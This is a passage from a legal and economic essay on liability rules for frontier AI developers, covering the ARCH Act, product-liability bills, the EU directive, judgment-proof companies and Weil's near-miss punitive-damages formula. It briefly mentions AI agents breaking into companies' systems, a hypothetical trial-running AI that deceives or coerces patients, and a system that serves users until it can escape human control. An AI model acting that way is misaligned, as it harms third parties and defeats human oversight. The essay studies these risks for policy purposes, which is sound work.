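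Under strict liability the developer pays after 40 percent of catastrophes, and it buys the comprehensive regime, which cuts the risk of catastrophe from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent. The two rules produce different results here only because carelessness is so hard to prove. If victims could prove it half the time, the developer would buy the comprehensive regime under negligence as well.

Some victims would lose their cases under any of these rules because of the kind of harm they suffered. Negligence law protects people mainly against physical injury and property damage, and only in narrow circumstances against purely financial or emotional losses. In Ramakrishnan's example, a model repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging anything, and the company spends heavily on investigating the threat and protecting itself. Tort law offers the company no remedy.

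This resembles what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Product liability would not help Hugging Face either, because it covers only products that a company has sold or distributed, and the models were in an internal test. For the same reason, it would not cover harm done with a model stolen from its developer.

### The ARCH Act

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, published a model bill for state legislatures. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, declares frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if they had followed industry practice and the model had behaved in ways nobody expected. The bill covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run.

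Harm counts as catastrophic if at least 100 people die, if at least 500 suffer substantial injury or illness, or if property damage exceeds $1 billion. A significant disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, regardless of cost. The existing rules still apply to harm below these thresholds.

A developer's liability therefore jumps at each threshold. The next table again values each death at $10 million and assumes that victims can prove carelessness where it exists.

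| Deaths | Harm | A careful developer owes | A careless developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $500 million | Nothing | $500 million |
| 99 | $990 million | Nothing | $990 million |
| 100 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 200 | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |

A careful developer would owe nothing for 99 deaths but $1 billion for 100. The bill doesn't cover property damage of $1 billion or less, but above that threshold the developer is liable for the full amount. The escaped worm, which did $400 million of damage, wouldn't reach the threshold.

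These jumps distort a careful developer's choice of precautions. Suppose a shutdown system would reduce the deaths in an accident from 150 to 90, preventing $600 million of harm but saving the developer $1.5 billion. A different system that reduced the deaths from 90 to 10 would prevent $800 million of harm and save the developer nothing. A court might find the developer negligent for leaving out the second system, but only if the victims could show that a reasonable developer would have installed it.

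The jump hardly matters for the largest catastrophes, because a developer that causes $200 billion in harm is far above every threshold and has the same incentives as under ordinary strict liability. Legislators could remove the jump by making developers strictly liable only for the harm beyond the threshold. The hundredth death would then add $10 million to the developer's liability, but each victim would receive much less.

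The thresholds also apply to harm that builds up gradually. Deaths count together if one developer's models cause them within any 12-month period, even in unrelated incidents. If a popular chatbot contributed to 99 suicides in a year, each family would have to prove negligence or a defect. One more death would make the developer strictly liable for all 100. The first families to sue would not know which rule applied, and the developer would have a strong reason to dispute the hundredth case because a billion dollars would be at stake.

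If several frontier developers contributed to a model, each is liable for the whole harm. Suppose one company trains a model, another improves its hacking skills, and the model then does $10 billion of damage. Victims can collect the full $10 billion from either company, which can then try to recover the other's share. If the second company has only $1 billion, the first bears the other $9 billion. This gives developers a reason to choose their partners carefully. A company below the computing threshold owes nothing under the bill, even if it removed a model's safeguards, but victims could still sue it for negligence.

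A developer that publishes its model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that anyone causes with the model or a model derived from it within five years. The time limit would make the risk easier to insure, and newer models will probably be more useful to an attacker by then. But people could still use copies of the old model after the five years end. The word "foreseeable" would bring back part of the negligence inquiry, because a court would have to decide what the developer could have expected.

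The bill combines a per-instance penalty with harm-based liability. A state's attorney general could seek up to $5 million per violation, with no cap if the violation involved a disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear what would count as a violation, because the strict liability section makes developers pay for harm but doesn't prohibit any conduct.

If each catastrophe is one violation, a $5 million penalty is trivial compared with $200 billion in damages. If each death is a violation, a catastrophe that killed 20,000 people could add $100 billion in penalties. On either reading, the penalty seems to apply only after a catastrophe, so it doesn't penalize developers for missing precautions that haven't yet caused one. The uncapped penalty for infrastructure resembles punitive damages, except that it doesn't require proof of outrageous conduct.

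### Laws and bills that keep a test of defect or fault

The Future of Life Institute drafted a second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, to cover harms below the ARCH Act's thresholds. It defines frontier models as products but still requires the victim to prove a defect. Courts would consider how well the developer tested the model, protected it from theft and ensured that humans could stop it. Developers would have to keep relevant records for at least six years. If the records were missing, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

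If both bills were in force, the amount a developer owes would jump less at 100 deaths. A developer whose model caused 99 deaths would have to pay if the model was defective, and would find it harder to hide a defect.

In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create federal product liability for AI systems of any size. Victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue over defective designs, missing warnings, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the bill, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*.

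The bill would spare victims the dispute over whether AI is a product. They would still have to prove that a "failure to exercise reasonable care" was a proximate cause of the harm, according to the test quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that developers could be liable if a reasonable alternative design was available. Victims therefore need an expert who can describe a safer model, and such experts are hard to find when only a few companies know how to build one.

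Under the AI LEAD Act, the victim could collect from the deployer if the developer is insolvent or outside the reach of US courts. The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, as long as the victim sued afterward. That would help victims but couldn't influence decisions that developers had already made. States could still pass stronger laws, including something like the ARCH Act.

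The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that day to write it into their own laws. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they don't have to prove carelessness.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a victim has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company doesn't. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

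Under the directive, a company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defense. The defense could matter a great deal for frontier AI, because a catastrophe might well come from behavior that no existing test would have revealed. The ARCH Act has no such defense. The directive also compensates only individuals, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not seek compensation under it.

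Two American proposals from the fall of 2026 concern AI agents. One is Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, which would clarify when developers are liable for harm their agents cause and make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Third parties need this help more than customers do because they have no contract with the developer.

Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Senators who favor such liability argue that it would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

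The Hawley-Murphy bill addresses a gap in the ARCH Act. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody and almost certainly did less than $1 billion of damage, so the ARCH Act would probably not apply to it. A law that makes developers pay for hacking by their AI systems gives them a reason to fix their containment after a near miss like this one, before a worse escape.

### The case for dropping the question of fault

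The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that victims "can't prove what they can't see," because the developer holds the evidence about a model's design and testing. It adds that frontier AI, like blasting, remains dangerous even with safeguards in place.

The first point is a good reason to help victims with evidence, but it doesn't by itself justify strict liability, because courts can order a company to hand over documents and the EU directive shows that legislators can attach legal consequences to refusal. The second point is stronger, because the activity-level problem under negligence comes from the danger that remains after every reasonable precaution.

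Weil applies this argument to dangers that nobody understands yet. If a model does harm through behavior that scientists can't predict or prevent, a court can't name any reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. He concludes that negligence law would not make the developer liable in such cases.

Ramakrishnan doubts that a jury would accept a developer's defense that it had released a dangerous model without any means of controlling it. That defense would invite punitive damages, and he found no case in which an AI developer had tried it. Developers instead say that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in *Raine*.

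He is probably right about juries, but the defense that developers do use requires a jury to judge whether a company's testing was reasonable. The jury has to rely on experts for this, and Ramakrishnan explains why victims may struggle to find any. Many of the best-qualified people have worked for the leading developers and may still own shares in them, and independent evaluators depend on the developers' cooperation for access to models. Under strict liability, the jury doesn't have to judge the testing. This seems a better argument for strict liability than the claim that negligence can't cover unpredictable behavior.

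### Benefits that developers don't capture

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its models cause while receiving only part of the benefit. Economists call the rest externalized benefits. He gives the example of a developer deciding how freely its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine.

Suppose the answers are worth $50 million a year to the public, and the developer earns $5 million a year from them. Even with reasonable precautions, a few people use the information to hurt themselves, and the expected harm is $10 million a year. The public is still $40 million better off with the answers. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm and lose $5 million a year, so it trains the model to refuse. Under negligence, it keeps answering because it took reasonable precautions and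 doesn't have to pay for the harm.

In 1880, an English judge gave the classic reply that if someone's profits from a dangerous machine don't cover the damage it does, the public is better off without it. But this assumes that the owner's profits reflect the machine's value to everyone, and in the medicine example the profits are a tenth of the total value.

Shavell and Weil's better reply is to keep strict liability and have the government subsidize activities that benefit others. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change the developer's decision, because the company would receive the money whether or not its model answered the questions. The government would have to subsidize particular capabilities in particular circumstances, and no agency could calculate those subsidies for a technology with so many uses.

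If the expected harm in the example is $60 million instead, strict liability leads the developer to stop answering, which is the right result. Under negligence, the developer stops only if it expects a court to decide that answering at all was careless, so a harmful service can continue. The drawback of strict liability is that it can also suppress valuable services.

Suppressing a useful answer is the more serious risk for everyday questions. It is less of a concern for a capability that could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. If the chance of such a catastrophe is 1 percent, the expected harm to others is $2 billion, and the capability's benefits to the public would have to be at least that large to justify it.

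Legislators could limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, but Ramakrishnan thinks that line would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid on its own is clearly dangerous, but one that finds flaws in sophisticated software, or only in simple programs, is harder to classify. He also expects that once many such models exist, publishing another may help defenders more than attackers.

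The ARCH Act avoids most of this difficulty because it makes strict liability depend on how much harm occurred. Its definition of a frontier model includes a capability test, but a catastrophe would nearly prove that the model met it. If only single disasters counted, a developer could let its model answer medical questions without much fear of strict liability. But the Act also adds up separate deaths over 12 months, which removes some of that protection and extends strict liability to ordinary chatbots, where the objection about lost benefits is strongest.

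### What comes out in a fault trial

Under negligence, victims must prove carelessness, so they have to find out what happened inside the company. Their lawyers demand test results, emails and records of who approved a release, and some of this material becomes public. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that investigations by private litigants have helped start car recalls. He also cites research suggesting that reputational damage deters companies more than the payment does.

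Lawsuits could be especially useful for preventing rare catastrophes, because a case over a single death may expose a practice that would eventually have done far more damage. For example, the Raine family alleges that OpenAI rushed a launch. If that is true, regulators and insurers would want to know whether the company also rushed its tests for more dangerous capabilities.

Strict liability would reduce this benefit without eliminating it. Victims' lawyers would still have a reason to investigate, because punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and in practice awards for pain and suffering do too. Negligence cases also produce less information than the theory implies, because most of them settle. *Garcia*, for example, ended before the evidence could be tested at a public trial.

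Any form of liability can also discourage a developer from looking for dangers. A test that reveals a problem becomes evidence that the company knew about it, which could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan finds this worrying because society depends on developers to discover what their models can do. He suggests that legislators could require higher damages when a developer failed to look for or disclose the harm it caused.

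In one respect, strict liability makes the problem worse, because it removes a reason not to publish a model's weights. If a criminal uses a model on the developer's own computers, the developer's logs may record it. If the criminal downloads the model, victims may never learn which model was involved. Publishing the weights therefore makes causation harder to prove, which saves the developer money under either rule. Under negligence, a jury may also decide that publishing them was careless, but under strict liability nothing offsets the saving. The ARCH Act's five-year rule doesn't solve this, because victims would still have to connect the attack to the published model.

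### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes a change to negligence law that would help victims while still basing liability on fault. If a model has clearly malfunctioned, the victim should be able to put the case to a jury without any other evidence of carelessness. The jury could then infer carelessness from the malfunction, but it would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

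Courts already reason this way about some accidents. Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself," a jury can infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens only when somebody has been careless. Many states have a similar rule for products that obviously fail.

Judges would need a definition of malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests that it could mean behavior that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a human did it. It could also mean behavior that violates a clear expectation of safety, or that the developer specifically intended to prevent. A chatbot that urged a teenager to kill himself would qualify under any of these definitions. So would an agent that broke into another company's systems, although the victim would still need a law that allowed recovery for that kind of loss.

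In the earlier calculation, victims proved carelessness in one case in three, and the developer bought only the advanced regime. If the malfunction doctrine raised that rate to two in three, a careless developer would pay after about 27 percent of catastrophes. The developer would then buy the comprehensive regime, as it would under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan acknowledges that strict liability would give victims less reason to uncover what the company did. But he thinks it would be unfair to make people with strong claims spend more on litigation for the public's benefit, and he expects the prospect of punitive damages to keep their lawyers investigating.

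The doctrine also does little for victims of misuse. If a terrorist asks for information that is useful in ordinary research and the model supplies it, the model may have worked as its developer intended, and the victims would have to prove carelessness in the usual way. The doctrine doesn't solve the activity-level problem either.

The EU presumes a defect after an obvious malfunction, and the company must then disprove it. That rule is close to the stronger version of this proposal, so European court cases will show how well such a rule works for AI, though probably not for several years.

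### Relying on existing law

Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up conflicts over who pays. Relying on courts spares officials from writing technical standards that could soon be outdated. Negligence law also already applies to every developer, including those that keep their most powerful models for internal use.

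It is doubtful that this law is strong enough. No US rule clearly makes a careful developer pay for a catastrophe, and it is unsettled whether a model counts as a product under product liability law. If an AI agent enters a company's systems but damages nothing, the company may have no claim. Judges could fill some of these gaps, but only slowly.

Ramakrishnan has become less confident in tort law. In 2024 he argued in the Wall Street Journal that it was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed safety rules might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. By 2026 he had concluded that such capabilities were emerging. He still prefers negligence to strict liability, but he now considers it urgent that independent experts or officials check developers' precautions before anyone is hurt.

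## What happens when the harm is larger than the developer's assets?

A judgment-proof developer has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) worked out how this affects the care a company takes and the activities it chooses.

He imagines an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars in losses, but the utility considers only the $100 million it could lose itself. It may therefore build a plant that isn't worth the danger and spend too little on running it safely.

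### Strict liability and negligence with $5 billion in assets

In Ramakrishnan's original version of the earlier example, the developer has $5 billion in assets, so its expected liability is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by $5 billion, not by the $200 billion of harm. The table shows the developer's expected total cost in millions of dollars, with the cheapest choice in bold.

| Safety regime | Strict liability, unlimited assets | Strict liability, $5 billion | Negligence, $5 billion, if courts require the advanced regime | Negligence, $5 billion, if courts require the comprehensive regime |
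|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Basic | 2,010 | **60** | 60 | **60** |
| Advanced | 1,050 | 75 | **50** | 75 |
| Comprehensive | **400** | 205 | 200 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer adopts only the basic regime, as it did when it owed $5,000 to each of a million victims, because the most it can pay is again $5 billion. The advanced regime would cost another $40 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but it would reduce the developer's expected liability by only $25 million.

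Negligence works better than strict liability here if courts require the advanced regime. The developer can spend $50 million on that regime and owe nothing, or spend $10 million and face $50 million of expected liability, for a total of $60 million, so it complies. Shavell explains that taking due care removes liability under negligence but only makes it less likely under strict liability.

If courts require the comprehensive regime, this advantage disappears. Complying costs $200 million, so the developer buys the basic regime and accepts that a court will find it negligent if harm occurs.

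A more lenient standard can therefore produce more care. Ganuza and Gomez (2003), in *Optimal Negligence Rule under Limited Liability*, prove this for injurers with limited assets and recommend lowering the standard to the strictest level the injurer would obey. This developer would obey any standard that costs less than $60 million. Relaxing the requirement from the comprehensive regime to the advanced one raises the developer's spending from $10 million to $50 million and halves the risk.

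The drawback is that richer developers would take less care. A company with $100 billion would buy the comprehensive regime if courts required it, but would stop at the advanced regime if that were enough to avoid liability. For Ganuza and Gomez, the best common standard therefore depends on how wealth is distributed among the companies it covers. Courts could set a separate standard for each company, but a developer could then reduce its obligations by keeping less money.

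Limited assets also weaken the main argument for strict liability, which is that it discourages excessive activity. Under strict liability with the basic regime, each release causes the public $2 billion of expected harm, but the developer expects to pay only $50 million in damages. It will release any model that earns more than $60 million before damages and safety costs. Under negligence with the advanced regime, it will release any model that earns more than $50 million before those costs, and each release causes $1 billion of expected harm. The developer releases too many models under either rule, but each release causes half as much expected harm under negligence.

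A developer in this position also wouldn't want to insure itself fully. At a fair price, coverage for a $200 billion catastrophe with a 1 percent chance costs $2 billion. The developer's own expected loss is $50 million, so 97.5 percent of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims.

### The limit on any payment after a catastrophe

Ramakrishnan uses his example to argue that negligence liability gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt both the advanced and the comprehensive regimes. He adds that the strength of the incentive depends on how closely the developer expects a court's view of reasonable care to follow the reduction in risk.

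He is right about the advanced regime even if the developer is unsure what a court will decide. Suppose a court would certainly find the basic regime careless but might accept the advanced one. The developer buys the advanced regime if it thinks the court is at least 60 percent likely to accept it.

The claim fails for the comprehensive regime, no matter how well the court judges. The developer can buy the basic regime for $10 million and run a 1 percent chance of losing $5 billion, for an expected cost of $60 million. No rule that collects only after the catastrophe can raise that cost. Punitive damages, for instance, would only add to a debt the developer already can't pay. Under a negligence rule, the developer could avoid $50 million of expected liability by adopting the comprehensive regime, but would have to spend an extra $190 million to do so.

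A fine for lacking the comprehensive regime can work even when the harm would exceed the developer's assets, because the state can collect the fine before anyone is hurt. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, a $2 billion fine is enough, and the developer can pay it. If they catch only one in a hundred, the fine would have to be $20 billion, which is more than the developer can pay.

Ramakrishnan also describes a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 percent risk of catastrophe, but a catastrophe from the more profitable release would do $5 trillion of damage instead of $1 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either catastrophe, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer was careful, and Ramakrishnan thinks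 even a modestly better chance of that would be a significant incentive because the stakes are so high.

When the harm is larger than a developer's assets, the developer can lose only those assets. Suppose the safer release raises its chance of escaping liability by a tenth of a percentage point. That is worth $900 million to a company with $900 billion, which might well change its decision. It is worth only $5 million to a company with $5 billion, and slightly higher profits from a less safe release would outweigh it.

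### How much a developer must have to lose

The next table gives the smallest amount of assets at which each regime becomes worth buying.

| Safety regime | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require that regime |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1 billion | $500 million |
| Advanced | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| Comprehensive | $37.5 billion | $30 billion |

Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, give a simple way to find the negligence figures. They divide the money each cheaper regime saves by the probability of an accident under that regime, and take the largest result. Choosing the advanced regime over the comprehensive one saves $150 million and leaves a 0.5 percent risk, which gives $30 billion. They suggest that legislators could use this method to decide how much capital companies in a dangerous industry should hold.

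The largest developers are worth far more than these levels. A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and the stock market has valued Alphabet at more than $3 trillion. Smaller companies can be worth less than all of them. Clearview AI's settlement implied that the whole company was worth about $225 million, and an AI developer of that size would not buy even the basic regime under either rule.

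Market value overstates what victims could collect, because much of it reflects expected future profits. If a catastrophe destroyed 95 percent of a $500 billion company's value, at most $25 billion would remain for the victims. The owners would still lose the full $500 billion, which matters for their incentives even though most of it would never reach the victims.

Once the harm far exceeds a developer's assets, the levels in the table don't depend on the size of the harm. Under strict liability, a developer with $40 billion buys the comprehensive regime whether the catastrophe would do $200 billion of damage or $10 trillion. Ten trillion dollars is roughly the harm in a scenario Weil describes, in which an AI system kills a million people, if each death counts as $10 million.

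A developer's indifference to the size of the harm is a serious problem if the worst catastrophes call for more expensive precautions. Suppose a further regime would cost $3 billion more than the comprehensive one and halve the remaining risk, from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. Against a $10 trillion catastrophe, it would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, which is more than its added cost. But a developer would have a financial reason to adopt it only if its assets exceeded $3 trillion under negligence or $6 trillion under strict liability, so OpenAI, at its 2025 valuation, would refuse under both rules.

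### When courts ask what carelessness caused

The advantage of negligence depends on how courts treat causation. The discussion so far applies to a rule under which a careless developer pays for any catastrophe, including one that would have happened even with reasonable care. Stremitzer and Tabbach show that if the developer pays only for catastrophes its carelessness caused, negligence and strict liability lead to the same care at every level of wealth, provided that courts set the standard correctly.

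A similar problem arises when courts require the advanced regime and the developer with $5 billion buys only the basic one. The risk is then 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, so carelessness accounts for half of the catastrophes. If investigators can always identify which catastrophes carelessness caused, the developer is liable only for those, and its expected liability falls from $50 million to $25 million. The basic regime then costs the developer $35 million in total, less than the $50 million needed to comply, so it goes back to the basic regime.

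Investigators may sometimes be able to tell whether the developer's carelessness caused the harm. In the worm example, they might establish that the worm escaped through the gap the company had failed to repair, and not through one nobody knew about. Often, though, they would know only that the carelessness had made a catastrophe more likely. A court that required proof that carelessness was more likely than not the cause would then award nothing, because the chance that it was the cause is exactly one half.

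Stremitzer and Tabbach write that courts often award full damages when the cause is uncertain. They favor a third method, which multiplies the damages by the probability that carelessness caused the harm. Half of $200 billion is still far more than the developer's $5 billion, so the developer would lose everything after any catastrophe and would comply with the advanced standard.

Negligence liability also weakens when courts set the standard of care too high, which they may do because a precaution that failed tends to look inadequate in hindsight. If courts required a regime costing $300 million, a developer with $33 billion in assets would ignore the standard and buy the advanced regime. If they had required only the comprehensive regime, the developer would have bought it.

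### Precautions that limit the damage

Limited assets have a different effect on precautions that make a catastrophe smaller rather than less likely. In *Judgment Proofness under Four Different Precaution Technologies* (Dari Mattiacci and de Geest, 2003), an injurer under strict liability that can affect only the size of the harm takes either the best level of care or none at all. This is because limiting the damage saves the injurer money only if the remaining harm is less than its assets.

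Suppose a shutdown system for runaway AI agents costs $20 million, and a developer with $5 billion in assets is subject to the basic regime. If the system would limit the damage to $100 billion, it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, but the developer would gain nothing by installing it because it would still lose everything in an accident. If the system would limit the damage to $4 billion, it would reduce the developer's expected liability by $10 million, which is less than the system costs. The developer would buy the system only if the remaining damage would be less than $3 billion.

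A negligence rule works much better for this kind of precaution. If courts require the basic regime and the shutdown system, the developer can avoid all liability by spending $30 million, half of what it would otherwise expect to pay. It then installs the system even if an accident would still cause $100 billion of damage. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest find that negligence reduces the effects of limited assets in all four of their models, which cover precautions that affect the probability of an accident, its size, or both.

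A developer may also buy the wrong kind of precaution. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets can spend $80 million on a better shutdown system that would limit the damage to $2 billion. The cheapest combination for society is this system with the basic regime, which costs $110 million in total, including the remaining expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer would bear all of that cost. It instead buys the advanced regime without the shutdown system, because its own expected cost is then $100 million.

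The developer then spends five times as much as it should on preventing a catastrophe and nothing on containing one. The chance of a catastrophe is half what it would have been, but the expected harm is $1 billion instead of $20 million. This happens even though the developer could have paid for all the harm if it had installed the system. A regulator that looked only at how often accidents happened would think this developer was unusually careful.

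### Can limited assets lead to too much care?

Shavell assumed that taking care doesn't reduce the money available for damages. That is true of a driver who pays attention to the road, but a company usually has to spend money on safety. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that such a company may take too little care or too much. It may take too much because, if an accident would bankrupt it, the money it spends on precautions would otherwise go to the victims.

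Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, express this as a discount. A dollar of care effectively costs the company one dollar minus the probability of an accident. If accidents are common, the discount can be large enough that the company overspends on care, but with a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, a dollar of care still costs 99 cents.

Counting this effect lowers our developer's total cost under the basic regime from $60 million to $59.9 million and changes none of its choices. *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents* (van 't Veld and Hutchinson, 2009) similarly finds that, in general, excessive care requires quite specific assumptions and is likely to be unimportant in practice. The substitution between types of precaution is a more realistic concern for AI. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (Dari-Mattiacci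 and de Geest, 2004) shows that it can arise even when spending on care does not reduce the company's assets.

Economists disagree about whether negligence keeps its advantage when care costs money. Miceli and Segerson find that it does, while *On the Judgment Proof Problem* concludes that strict liability then leads to more care. In this example the effect is far too small to reverse the ranking, because it changes the asset levels of $30 billion and $37.5 billion by less than 0.2 percent.

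### What owners and managers stand to lose

A catastrophe could cost the owners more than the assets a court can seize, because customers might leave, engineers might resign, and governments might shut the company down. Suppose the owners of the $5 billion developer also expect $35 billion in future profits, all of which a catastrophe would destroy. They would then have $40 billion to lose, enough to make the comprehensive regime worth buying under either rule.

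This protection is weakest for companies in financial trouble. A developer that will run out of money next year unless its new model succeeds has few future profits to protect, so it may gain from releasing the model early. Even a profitable developer has no more to lose from a $10 trillion catastrophe than from a smaller one that would also end its business.

Managers have their own reasons for caution. They may own shares, and they would probably lose their jobs and reputations after a disaster. In the worst cases they might die along with everyone else, although one manager's life is a tiny part of the total harm. But they may also gain from taking risks, for example through a bonus for a successful launch that they keep whatever happens later.

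The legal rule can affect who has influence inside the company. Ramakrishnan points out that under negligence, a developer's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following the best safety practices offers some protection against insolvency. The lawyer can't make this argument under strict liability, so Ramakrishnan expects business staff and programmers to make more of the decisions. His account is plausible for the advanced regime, where following the lawyer's advice also saves money, but less so for the comprehensive regime, where anyone who checked the figures would see that ignoring the advice is $140 million cheaper.

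The threat of prison can deter a manager even when the company has no assets left to lose. Shavell lists it among the remedies for limited assets, though he notes that such punishment burdens society. Courts can also extend liability to parties that have their own money and some control over the company, such as a parent corporation. Legislators can instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets or to buy insurance, so that the money is there from the start. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares these two remedies.

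## Can a developer be made to pay for a catastrophe before it happens?

If a developer couldn't pay for a catastrophe afterward, the law can try to collect earlier, either when a smaller accident reveals the danger or before the developer releases the model. The first approach extends an older idea about harms that go unpunished. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Suppose a developer's AI agents do $10 million of damage each time they break into a company, but victims can trace only one break-in in four to the developer. The developer should pay $40 million for each break-in that victims trace, $10 million as compensation and $30 million as punitive damages. This factor of four, called a damages multiplier, follows the same arithmetic as dividing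 a fine by the chance of detection.

When US courts set punitive damages, they instead emphasize how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. Polinsky and Shavell see a tension between that practice and the goal of deterrence. They also doubt that punishing a corporation punishes the employees at fault, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost.

A multiplier doesn't help when the catastrophe itself would bankrupt the developer. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) proposes that when an AI system does limited harm in a way that reveals a much larger danger, the victims should collect punitive damages for the catastrophe that could have happened.

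### Weil's formula

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces them, and some become ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe when it released it. A system with larger goals and the same willingness to deceive could have done far more damage.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for the punitive damages S that each victim would receive:

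S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm no court could make the developer pay for, because it would exceed the developer's assets and insurance or leave nobody to sue. CP is the victim's loss, and CT is the total harm the developer could be expected to cause and pay for. EP measures how closely the victim's injury is tied to the larger danger, and EA is the average of that measure over all the injuries.

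Economists call EP an elasticity. It is 1 if the precautions that would have halved the victim's expected injury would also have halved the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they would have cut that risk by only 10 percent.

Suppose the clinical trial system created a 0.3 percent chance of a $200 billion catastrophe that nobody could pay for, so N is $600 million. It also did $40 million of ordinary harm, half to patients it deceived and half to hospitals whose appointments it mixed up. Deception has an elasticity of 1 and scheduling errors have an elasticity of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. The patients receive $600 million × ½ × 1/0.6, or $500 million, and the hospitals receive $100 million. The developer pays N in total, but most of it goes to the patients, whose injuries were more closely related to the catastrophic risk. The developer therefore gains more by preventing deception than by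 preventing scheduling errors.

### The price of a near miss

The formula can restore the incentive that limited assets take away. In the earlier example, the developer with $5 billion buys only the basic regime, and a catastrophe would leave $195 billion of harm that no court could make it pay for. Suppose that for every release that would end in catastrophe, 40 would each end in a near miss that does $25 million of damage to one company.

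Under the comprehensive regime, the chance of a catastrophe is 0.1 percent and the chance of a near miss is 4 percent. N is then $195 million and CT is $1 million. The victim's loss of $25 million is 25 times CT, so the punitive damages are 25 times N, or $4.875 billion. The award is the same under the other regimes because both risks rise together. The table shows the developer's expected total cost under strict liability, in millions of dollars, with the cheapest choice in bold.

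| Safety regime | Chance of a near miss | Cost without punitive damages | Cost with punitive damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 120 | 4,020 |
| Basic | 40% | **70** | 2,020 |
| Advanced | 20% | 80 | 1,055 |
| Comprehensive | 4% | 206 | **401** |

The last column is almost the same as for a developer with unlimited assets.

This depends on measuring CT as an average over everything that might have happened. Weil also suggests that courts could instead estimate the compensable harm the system actually did. CT would then be $25 million, and the developer would owe only $195 million after a near miss. Since a near miss has a 4 percent chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay about $8 million for $195 million of expected harm. It would still buy the comprehensive regime in this example, but it would have little reason to release fewer models. Weil's shortcut works for a chatbot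 with millions of users, whose small harms add up to a predictable total, but it works badly for rare break-ins, where the near miss is a matter of luck.

### Catastrophes without near misses

The scheme still works when near misses are fairly rare. If they were only seven times as common as catastrophes, the award would be about $28 billion. The developer couldn't pay it, but the prospect of losing everything after a near miss would still make the comprehensive regime worthwhile. If near misses were five times as common, the developer would stop at the advanced regime, and if they never happened, it would return to the basic one.

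Weil concedes this point, writing for the Institute for Law & AI that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots. Elsewhere he adds that it isn't clear to him that any politically viable policy would do much about them. He explains in Noema that such risks might exist because a system that understood its situation might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Developers can count less on an early failure to reveal the danger as their systems become more capable, so the proposal may work worst for the most important models.

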